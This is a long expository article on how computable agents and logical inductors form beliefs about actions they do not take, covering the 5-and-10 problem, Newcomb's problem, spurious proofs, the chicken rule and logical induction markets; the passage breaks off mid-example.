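# How logical inductors and other computable agents form beliefs about actions they do not take

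## What it means to hold a belief about an action one will not take

In nearly every version of decision theory, an agent assigns each available action an expected utility, then takes an action with the highest one. The other expected utilities are for actions it never takes. This causes little trouble for a person choosing a dish from a menu, but it becomes a serious problem for a computer program that can reason about its own code. Such a program may be able to work out in advance which action it will take, and supposing that it takes any other action then contradicts what it has worked out. Researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have tried to say what such a program should believe about the actions it does not take, and whether it could learn those beliefs from experience. Much of their work uses logical inductors, computable processes that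 assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

### A program inside its own decision problem

The simplest setting is deterministic. An early blog post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes it with two Python functions. The function agent() returns an integer that encodes an action, and world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. Here A stands for both the agent program and its output, so "A = a" means that the program outputs the action a, and U stands for the utility that world() returns. Both programs are fixed code, so A has one output and U has one value, just as 6288 + 1048 has one value.

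A textbook optimizer has a function f from actions to rewards, tries each action as an input and returns the one with the highest f(a). The utility U is not such a function, since the world program already contains the agent and has no empty slot for an action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) builds its survey of the subject on this contrast. Someone outside the problem can recover a function by replacing A in the world program with another program and running the result. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this person has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the work. The code need not mark where the agent is. The world program may contain a second copy of A, perhaps in another programming language, or a routine that predicts A without copying it, and the resulting function can depend on whether one replaces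 those parts too.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask in what sense a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment could have taken any action other than the one it will select. They set aside which actions belong on the list of options and ask how the agent should evaluate each action on a given list. Here, an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action means the utility it expects if it were to take that action, whether or not it will. An agent that chooses by comparing actions needs a counterfactual expectation for every action on the list, including those it will reject, because it is supposed to reject them on the basis of these expectations.

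Self-knowledge makes beliefs about untaken actions hard to supply. A program can have access to its own source code, through a standard technique called quining, and can reason about that code like any other. Running the code to find its own output would lead to an endless regress, but the program can look for a proof instead, and a proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run. In the usual Bayesian idealization, the agent doesn't need to search for the proof. A Bayesian probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, an assumption called logical omniscience, and the output of a deterministic program is a logical truth about that program. A logically omniscient, deterministic agent that knows its code therefore knows its action before it acts.

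The running example in this literature is the 5-and-10 problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The world program returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. The example is useful because the agent should clearly take the $10, so a method of evaluating actions that leads it to take the $5 must be flawed.

### Dividing by zero

The most familiar way to evaluate an action is to ask how probable each outcome is given that the agent takes it. For any statement φ, the ratio formula defines this conditional probability as

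P(φ | A=a) = P(φ and A=a) / P(A=a).

The conditional expectation of U, written E[U | A=a], is the average of the possible values of U, each weighted by its probability given that A=a.

Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem is certain that it will take the $5. Then P(A=10) is zero, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and gets ten dollars. The ratio formula therefore gives 0/0, which is undefined. The agent can know the world program completely and still be unable to derive from its probabilities that taking the $10 would get it ten dollars.

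One can patch the formula with a convention, but the agent's choice then depends on the convention. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of the rule that leaves actions of probability zero out of the comparison. An agent that is certain of taking the $5 then has nothing to compare it with, so it takes the $5. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general observation, from 1977, that suitable certainties will make such an agent do anything, whatever it knows about the world. Another convention would give impossible actions a default value. With a default of 0, the agent again takes the $5, as it was certain it would. With a default of 7, it takes the $10, so its certainty was false. An agent can thus be correctly certain of taking the $5 only if its convention undervalues the $10. In that case, nothing that happens to it will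 contradict either the certainty or the convention.

Keeping every probability slightly above zero gives each action a defined conditional expectation, but not necessarily a sensible one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. For a numerical example of this kind, suppose the agent gives probability 0.001 to taking the $10, all of it in situations where radiation has damaged its hardware and repairs will cost $20. Its conditional expectation for the $10 is 10 − 20 = −10, against 5 for the other bill, so it takes the $5. Its probabilities are correct, since the damage does accompany the better action in the rare cases where the agent takes it. The ratio formula does not distinguish what accompanies an action from what the action causes.

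### Three readings of "if I took it"

The sentence "if I took the $10, I would get ten dollars" can mean at least three things, and each corresponds to a way of computing counterfactual expectations.

As a conditional probability, the sentence describes what the agent should expect on learning that it takes the $10. This is the natural reading for facts about the world, but learning of an action also gives evidence about the agent's reasons for it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible agent picked up the $1, we should infer that she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if she were simply to pick up the $1 instead of the $100, she would end up with $99 less. A LessWrong reference page, *5 and 10*, contains a version of the running example with the same flaw. An agent that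 trusts itself to maximize money supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be the larger sum, and takes it.

A causal reading removes the inference from the action back to its reasons. In the best-known formal version, Judea Pearl represents a situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if the agent did a, one sets the action variable to a, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. If the graph comes with a rule for computing each variable from its causes, the calculation never divides by P(A=a), so even an action the agent is certain not to take gets a value. But somebody has to supply the graph. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a computer contains transistors but no single node labelled "the agent's action", and that it is not obvious how to add one, especially if the program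 runs on several machines or if the computation behind an action has effects of its own, such as overheating the hardware.

The remaining reading is logical consequence. The agent takes "A = 10" as a premise and works out what follows about U from the code of the two programs. This requires no graph, and copies of the agent need no special treatment because logic determines what the premise implies about them. But a false premise implies everything. If A in fact outputs 5, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both true, so truth alone does not distinguish the sensible statement from the absurd one. An agent that searches for proofs of such statements can take the $5 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking the $10.

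In the 5-and-10 problem, all three readings give the right answer to an outside observer who does not yet know what the agent will do. They give different answers when the agent knows too much about itself and, for different reasons, when something else in the world knows about the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose predictions of such choices have been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

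Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest conditional expectation. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000,

E[U | both boxes] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

EDT recommends taking only one box, and with these payoffs it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

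Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, under some notion of what the action causes. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the opaque box. Let p be the probability that it is full. The agent can expect $1,000,000p from taking the opaque box alone and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from taking both. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. A predictor can follow this argument too, so agents that act on it usually find the opaque box empty.

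Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, but they call it probably the most popular version of expected utility maximization. Its defenders say that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people, and they can also cite the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. Under EDT the agent should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but most people agree with CDT that she should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate a rival to both theories, answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action she expects, not to how the agent thinks, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. In their theory, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, which changes an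 accurate prediction along with the action but leaves the lesion unchanged. This requires a graph of logical as well as causal dependence, and they concede that how to infer such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their approach.

Problems in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice are called Newcomblike. The division by zero can recur in these problems, because the EDT calculation above assumes that the agent gives both actions nonzero probability. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, the conditional expectation of taking one is undefined, and she takes both under the rule that drops impossible actions. The calculations also assume that the agent is told how reliable the predictor is or is given the causal graph. Philosophers seldom examine this assumption, but a program that has to form its own beliefs needs a way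 to get this information.

### Uncertainty about one's own code, and a sequence of problems

Part of the trouble came from assuming logical omniscience, which no real reasoner has. A person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the trillionth digit of pi. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that may know a program's full code and have a complete grasp of logic, yet still be unsure what the program will output. Such a reasoner can give "A = 5" and "A = 10" probabilities strictly between zero and one, even though one of them is logically impossible, and the ratio formula then returns a number for each action. Logical inductors are one way to produce such probabilities.

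Giving up omniscience does not by itself settle what the number should be. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents without omniscience may run into the same problem. Such an agent can become nearly certain of its action by ordinary induction, for instance because programs very much like it have always taken the $5.

That remark assumes that there are other programs to learn from, and a single deterministic choice offers none. Theorists therefore replace the single agent with a sequence of agents A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, which face a corresponding sequence of problems U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, for example, defines an agent as a computable sequence of computable functions. The agent A_n chooses using probabilities P_n, which draw on more computation as n grows and can take into account what earlier agents did and received. In the sequential 5-and-10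 problem, U_n is the number of dollars that A_n takes. The sequence succeeds if A_n = 10 for every n beyond some point, or for all but a small fraction of the n, so early mistakes do not count.

The sequence turns one unrepeatable decision into many similar ones, so the result of taking the $10 in round 3 can inform the choice in round 300. But it supplies data only about actions that some agent in the sequence has taken. If every A_n takes the $5, P_n can become extremely accurate about taking the $5 while its predictions about taking the $10 are never tested.

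We can reasonably ask two things of such an agent's beliefs. Its beliefs about the action it takes should be accurate: as n grows, the utility that A_n expects from its own choice should approach the utility it receives. The agent can learn this from experience, because it observes the utility it receives in each round. Accuracy is a doubtful standard for beliefs about the other actions, because no observation bears on them directly, and Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals. These beliefs should still lead to good choices, although people disagree about which choice is good in Newcomb's problem. This requirement permits some absurd beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows that she will take the $10. When she asks herself what would have happened if she had taken the $5, she concludes that she would have to be blind.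 This belief does her no harm, because she still expects less from the $5 and takes the $10. But an agent that takes the $5 because of an equally absurd belief about the $10 loses five dollars every round.

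## Counterfactuals from proofs, up to 2015

The logical reading of "if I took it" leads to a simple design. From the code of the two programs, the agent tries to prove statements of the form

A = a → U = u.

The arrow is the "if ... then" of formal logic. The agent usually searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can also express statements about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. The agent then takes the action with the highest proved utility. Researchers designed such agents to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy for responding to observations rather than a single action. In the problems below, the agent observes nothing before it acts, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action.

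In the 5-and-10 problem, the sensible statements "A = 5 → U = 5" and "A = 10 → U = 10" have short proofs because they follow from the world program, whatever the agent's code is. But the agent may also be able to prove other statements about the same actions.

### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

Let □P mean "PA proves P". Anyone who trusts PA believes that □P → P holds for every statement P. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself. In symbols,

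□(□P → P) → □P.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "not P" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that PA does not prove P. It thereby proves its own consistency, since adding "not P" leads to a contradiction only if PA proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves P.

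Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to an agent that spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The argument then runs as follows.

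1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well, like any implication with a false premise. Hence P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so PA can reproduce them. PA therefore proves □P → P.
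6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

(If the search has a length limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and a limit that is high enough.)

The agent has a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets 0, and this implication is true because the agent takes the $5. But it is false as a belief about what the agent would get by taking the $10, and it is never refuted because it keeps the agent from taking the $10. Such a belief is called a spurious counterfactual. A longer proof search does not help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find this proof.

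This agent is biased towards the $5 because finding a proof triggers that action. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers an agent that searches for a provable utility for each action separately and takes the action with the highest one. For this agent, step 2 can fail, because it may find the sensible proof about the $10 first. If the step always worked, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

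The argument does work if PA can prove enough about the order of the search. Suppose that for each action the agent tests possible utilities one at a time and keeps the first one it can prove, starting with 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. If PA proves A ≠ 10, then it proves "A = 10 → U = 0", so the agent values the $10 at 0 and the $5 at 5, and it takes the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if A ≠ 10 is provable, then A ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 10.

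That order is contrived, but a reasonable-looking search can also go wrong. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* changes the world program so that it performs a long computation before it returns the 10. A natural proof that the better action is best has to include the steps of this computation, whereas a spurious proof in favour of the worse action can leave them out and may be much shorter. An agent that first examines the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious one. If the long computation returned 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice based on a spurious proof.

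### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Vladimir Slepnev presented in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. The agent can find out whether a statement is provable by using the oracle on a program that stops only if it finds a proof. The agent then proceeds in three steps.

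1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a some utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the phrase "playing chicken with the universe". This rule blocks the spurious proof. PA proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from the world program alone. If PA also proved "A = 10 → U = 0", it would prove A ≠ 10, since U has only one value. The agent would then take the $10 at step 1, making A ≠ 10 false. So if PA is sound (it proves only true statements), it does not prove "A = 10 → U = 0", and step 2 finds only the sensible utilities.

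The agent never carries out its threat. It would take an action at step 1 only if PA had proved that it would not take that action, and a sound system proves nothing false. The threat works by preventing PA from proving which bill the agent rejects. We can still work out that the agent takes the $10 by assuming that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

Slepnev applies the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The world program calls A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to compute the payoff. PA proves from this code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The chicken rule excludes proofs of any other values, so the agent takes one box.

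Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with this rule appears to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its code.

### Agents without an explicit rule

An agent with an oracle does not need step 1 if it searches in the right order. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it checks each action in turn, stopping to take the first action a for which PA proves A = a → U = o.

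In the 5-and-10 problem, this agent first looks for a proof that some action gives U = 10. It cannot find a proof of "A = 5 → U = 10", because it would then take the $5 and get U = 5, making the proved statement false. It does find a proof of "A = 10 → U = 10", so it takes the $10. Even if "A = 10 → U = 0" were provable, the agent's choice would not change, because the search ends before it reaches U = 0. More generally, taking the chosen action makes the first half of the proved implication true, so the second half must be true too. No action has a better provable outcome, because the agent would have found it earlier.

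The agent that took the $5 acted on a low estimate of the other action's value, and never tested that estimate because it didn't take that action. The new agent instead acts on a high estimate of the value of the action it takes, so the result would refute that estimate if it were false.

cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, has a variant that collects every provable pair of action and outcome and chooses the pair with the best outcome. (cousin_it is Slepnev's username, and the post was already under discussion by early 2015.) Benja Fallenstein pointed out in the comments that such an agent may still prove spurious counterfactuals, but only if it obtains the best possible outcome anyway.

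Benson-Tilsen proves that playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result for his class of agents. In his theorem, playing chicken means testing the highest possible utility first for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the highest utility. The agent would then take an action it had proved it would not take, which is impossible if PA is sound. Agents that test the highest utility first therefore play chicken without needing a separate rule.

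No computer can run an agent that consults a halting oracle, but if there are finitely many actions and outcomes, one can often calculate what it would do. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the method with a two-action example. The world program returns 10 if A = 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", and otherwise it takes action 2. Write p for "A = 1" and q for "U = 10". The agent's code gives p ↔ □(p → q), and the world program gives q ↔ p. Substituting p for q yields

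p ↔ □(p → p).

Since PA proves the tautology p → p, the right-hand side is true. So p is true, and the agent takes action 1. Agents described by such formulas are called modal agents, after the modal logic that treats □ as an operator. A theorem of that logic guarantees an essentially unique solution as long as p occurs on the right only inside a □. This restriction suits these agents because the world program can run the agent, but the agent can learn about the world program only by checking what is provable.

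The implicit threat protects only the agent that makes it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose we use the same search to find the best action for this program. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that outputting Med would lead to 3, and the search may return Med. The program does not refute the proof, because it outputs Low regardless.

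### Proof length

A more general account would distinguish sensible implications from vacuous ones even when both are provable. According to *Counterfactual Induction*, one of the earliest attempts relied on proof length. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → not ψ. A reasoner that checks short proofs first would then find the legitimate consequence before its negation.

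Suppose an agent takes the $5 after a long calculation. The statement "A = 10 → U = 10" has a short proof from the world program, but a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" would normally have to work through the whole calculation to show that A is not 10. In this case, the conjecture gives the right answer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where it gives the wrong one. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10" and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. Yet PA proves that it would yield 0:

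1. Suppose A = 1. Then the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
2. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A = 1, and hence U = 10.
3. Action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, so U = 0.

PA does not prove "A = 1 → U = 10". If it did, the two implications together would refute A = 1, even though the agent would take action 1. So the agent takes action 2, and the conjecture implies that if it had taken action 1, it would have received nothing and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

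If the agent checks only proofs up to length n, both implications are provable, so their proof lengths can be compared even if the sensible one has no proof when the search is unlimited. The absurd one has a proof whose length grows only in proportion to log n, while every proof of the sensible one is longer than n.

According to the post, the error is in the first step, which is an inference from the action back to the proof search that caused it. Conditional probabilities have the same defect when an action counts as evidence about the agent's reasons. A similar argument later became the basis of the Troll Bridge problem.

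*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a repair that gives each statement a value between 0 and 1. The value is close to 1 if the statement has a much shorter proof than its negation from a chosen set of axioms, which may contradict one another. If the axioms include both "PA is consistent" and "A = 1", then U = 10 follows from the world program in a few lines, while deriving U = 0 takes a longer proof that uses Gödel's theorem. The measure therefore correctly gives U = 10 the higher value, but according to an update to the post, this version also fails on another counterexample.

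The repair also shows how much such counterfactuals depend on the reasoner. Adding an axiom to the reasoner changes the legitimate consequence of action 1 from 0 to 10, even though the two programs stay the same. A reasoner that has already stored A ≠ 10 as a theorem can derive any consequence of A = 10 in a couple of lines, so proof length no longer separates the sensible consequences from the rest. The post makes a related comparison with mathematicians, who can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because its proof is so long. They would find this much harder for a falsehood with a short refutation.

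### When there is no proof

All of these agents need a proof that connects each promising action to its utility. Slepnev's agent gives up if it cannot find one for some action. Soares and Fallenstein note that proofs may be unavailable when the environment is random, or when PA is too weak, which can happen if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

Experience is of little help to a proof-based agent. Suppose it has taken the same action in a thousand similar problems and received $10 each time. It can add these results to its axioms, but they do not imply that the action will yield $10 in the next problem. Unless the agent can prove this from the code of the next world program, it has no estimate of the payoff, whereas a person would confidently expect another $10.

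With probabilities, the agent could generalize from such a record, but it would again face the problem of conditioning on actions with probability zero. Benson-Tilsen considers a probabilistic chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it gives probability zero. He warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability of those actions to an infinitesimal. Later agents instead take every action occasionally, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes as the analogue of the chicken rule. For this to help, the agent must also be able to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove and improve those probabilities as results come in.

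## Logical induction and the first proposals, 2016 to 2017

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities. The method was built to form beliefs, and the paper points out that it is not a decision-making algorithm.

### Sentences as contracts

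Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day n, the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, at which it must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists, P_1, P_2, P_3, ...

The reasoner gradually receives established facts from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they appear in one of these sets.

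A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders for each day. The size of an order can depend on that day's prices and on earlier ones. For example, a trader might buy whichever is cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sell the more expensive one. It profits from any difference between the two prices without predicting whether φ is true.

Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning that they can write down their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that this standard of efficiency is not crucial to the definition. Orders must also vary continuously with the prices. To see why, let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys χ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. This trader places an order at every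 price. If its orders instead changed gradually from buying to selling, there would be a price in between at which it neither bought nor sold.

### What counts as exploitation

The definition of a logical inductor depends on how one values a trader's holdings while many sentences are still unsettled. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. Call a world plausible on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence in D_n true. In any given world, a trader's holdings have a definite value, namely its cash plus $1 for each share of a true sentence it owns, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without owning it. Now collect the values of the holdings on every day n, in every world plausible on that day:

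{ W(T_1 + ... + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }.

Here T_i stands for the trades of day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(...) is their value in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

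Suppose, for example, that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 20. Until then, some plausible worlds make the sentence false, and in those worlds the trader has lost $9.50 by day 19. From day 20 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is 50 cents ahead on each share it has bought. Its gains have no upper limit, and it exploits the market.

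A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The criterion weakens an older standard of rationality, under which a reasoner should never accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet that standard, because a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner does not can win money from the reasoner. A logical inductor may lose money to such a bookmaker, but it cannot lose an unlimited amount if the bookmaker is efficient and has bounded risk.

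### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three routines.

1. Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. A trader that has used up its budget stops trading.
2. TradingFirm merges all the traders into one. It works from a numbered list of every efficiently computable trader, and on day n it adds up the orders of the first n. Each trader appears once for every whole-number budget b, and the orders of trader k with budget b get the weight 2^(−k−b).
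3. MarketMaker examines the merged strategy and looks for prices at which it would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whatever the world turns out to be.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist. The proof uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the merged trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the merged trader buys shares only if they cost $1 and sells them only if they cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. MarketMaker finds a close enough approximation by brute-force search.

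Over all days, the merged trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market. But if any trader on the list exploited the market, the merged trader would too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders under a sufficient budget, and its other components together can lose at most $2. Therefore, no trader on the list exploits the market.

This proof works for any order of the list, but the order affects the prices. Traders near the front have more weight, and traders that have won money can place larger bets than those that have lost it. A trader's influence on prices is called its wealth. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and no computable function bounds how long it takes for the price of a theorem to settle near $1.

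### Patterns in computations

Logical inductors can recognize a pattern in what is provable without waiting for the proofs. If an efficient program can write down theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, one after another, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. This result is called provability induction.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, running the program on input n proves the statement "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2". Suppose that, for some fixed ε > 0, the price of the nth statement on day n were below 1 − ε infinitely often. A trader could then buy a share at such a price, wait until the deductive process confirmed the statement, and buy again the next time the price was that low. It would gain at least ε each time and never have more than $1 at stake.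 So an inductor must eventually price the nth statement near $1 by day n, even if the program would not finish running on input n until long after day n.

The inductor may still be unable to tell which of the three outputs the program will give, but it learns to make their probabilities add up to about 1. If the outputs look random to every efficient trader, its probabilities approach the outputs' frequencies. For instance, it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7, assuming such digits are hard to predict.

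These results apply to the sequence of agents A_n and utilities U_n. The sentence "A_n = 5" is a short statement about a program, even if the program takes very long to run. If every A_n takes the $5, then P_n("A_n = 5") approaches 1. The inductor also has an expected value for U_n. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, this is the average of the day-n prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". Other quantities only need rescaling. If an efficient program can work out each round's utility before the next round begins, the average difference between expected and actual utility goes to zero. The inductor's beliefs about the action the agent takes are therefore accurate, at least on average.

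Provability induction is much less useful for the action the agent does not take. Suppose again that every A_n takes the $5. Then "A_n = 10 → U_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 → U_n = 0" are both theorems for every n, though the second is a theorem only because its premise is false. Both sequences are easy to write down, so the prices of both implications approach $1, and the inductor comes to believe the absurd one as strongly as the sensible one.

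### Beliefs about its own probabilities

A program computes the inductor's prices, so the inductor also assigns probabilities to sentences about those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities it assigns on day n to sentences about its day-n prices become accurate as n grows. Suppose an efficient program generates the sentences φ_n and chooses bounds a_n and b_n for their prices. The inductor gives "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" a probability close to 1 if the price lies between the bounds by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it lies outside them by at least a small margin. Both the margins and the errors shrink to zero in the limit.

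Between those cases, the inductor can avoid paradox by staying uncertain. Let χ_n be the sentence "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8". If the price of χ_n were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it; if the price were clearly above, it would be false and they would sell. As n grows, the price converges to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 80 cents it is on.

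If an agent consults P_n to choose an action, its choice depends on the inductor's own prices, so the inductor can learn to predict that choice unless the comparison between actions is very close. When the agent behaves regularly, the inductor loses most of its logical uncertainty about the action before the agent acts. That uncertainty was supposed to keep the probability of each action away from zero.

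### What the paper expects of counterpossible beliefs

A counterpossible question asks what would be the case if something impossible were true, such as "What would happen if this program output 10?" when the program outputs 5. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that a good reasoner might have, and the sixteenth is giving reasonable answers to counterpossible questions. They show that logical inductors have the first twelve properties, but they call the sixteenth "interesting but unclear".

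Their example is again Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned the existence of certain elliptic curves. This seems a better answer than "1 would equal 2", which has been available since the theorem was proved in 1994. Garrabrant and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect an inductor to do well here. Until the deductive process rules out the worlds in which the theorem is false, the prices have to allow for those worlds, and if the proof takes a long time, the inductor's beliefs about them are probably reasonable. But they have not proved that this happens. In the limit, the inductor assigns probability 0 to the theorem being false, and nothing guarantees that its probabilities conditional on the theorem being false are sensible.

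An agent is in a worse position than the mathematician of 1993. Like the mathematician, it acts before the deductive process has settled the question, but because of provability induction, its logical inductor may already assign the untaken action a probability close to zero. The main attraction of logical inductors is that they can predict what will be proved before a proof is found, but this ability shortens the period in which one could expect reasonable counterpossible beliefs.

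The paper does prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. This is a strong guarantee when ψ is consistent with the theory. But if ψ is "A = 10" for a program that outputs 5, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Once the deductive process reveals this, no plausible worlds remain in which to value the traders' holdings. No trader can then make unlimited gains, so any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

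The paper adopts the convention that everything has conditional probability 1 given a condition whose price is exactly zero. An agent that followed this convention would expect the highest possible utility from an action with price zero, and so would normally take it, much as it would under the chicken rule. If the price is tiny but positive, the agent's choice instead depends on the ratio of two tiny prices.

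### A bet that is cancelled unless the agent acts

Traders can bet directly on such a ratio with a conditional contract, a bet that is cancelled if a stated condition turns out false. The contract requires no new kind of share. Suppose the market has the following prices one day, and that taking the $10 could yield only 10 or 0.

- "A = 10" costs 10 cents.
- "A = 10 and U = 10" costs 6 cents.
- "A = 10 and U = 0" costs 4 cents.

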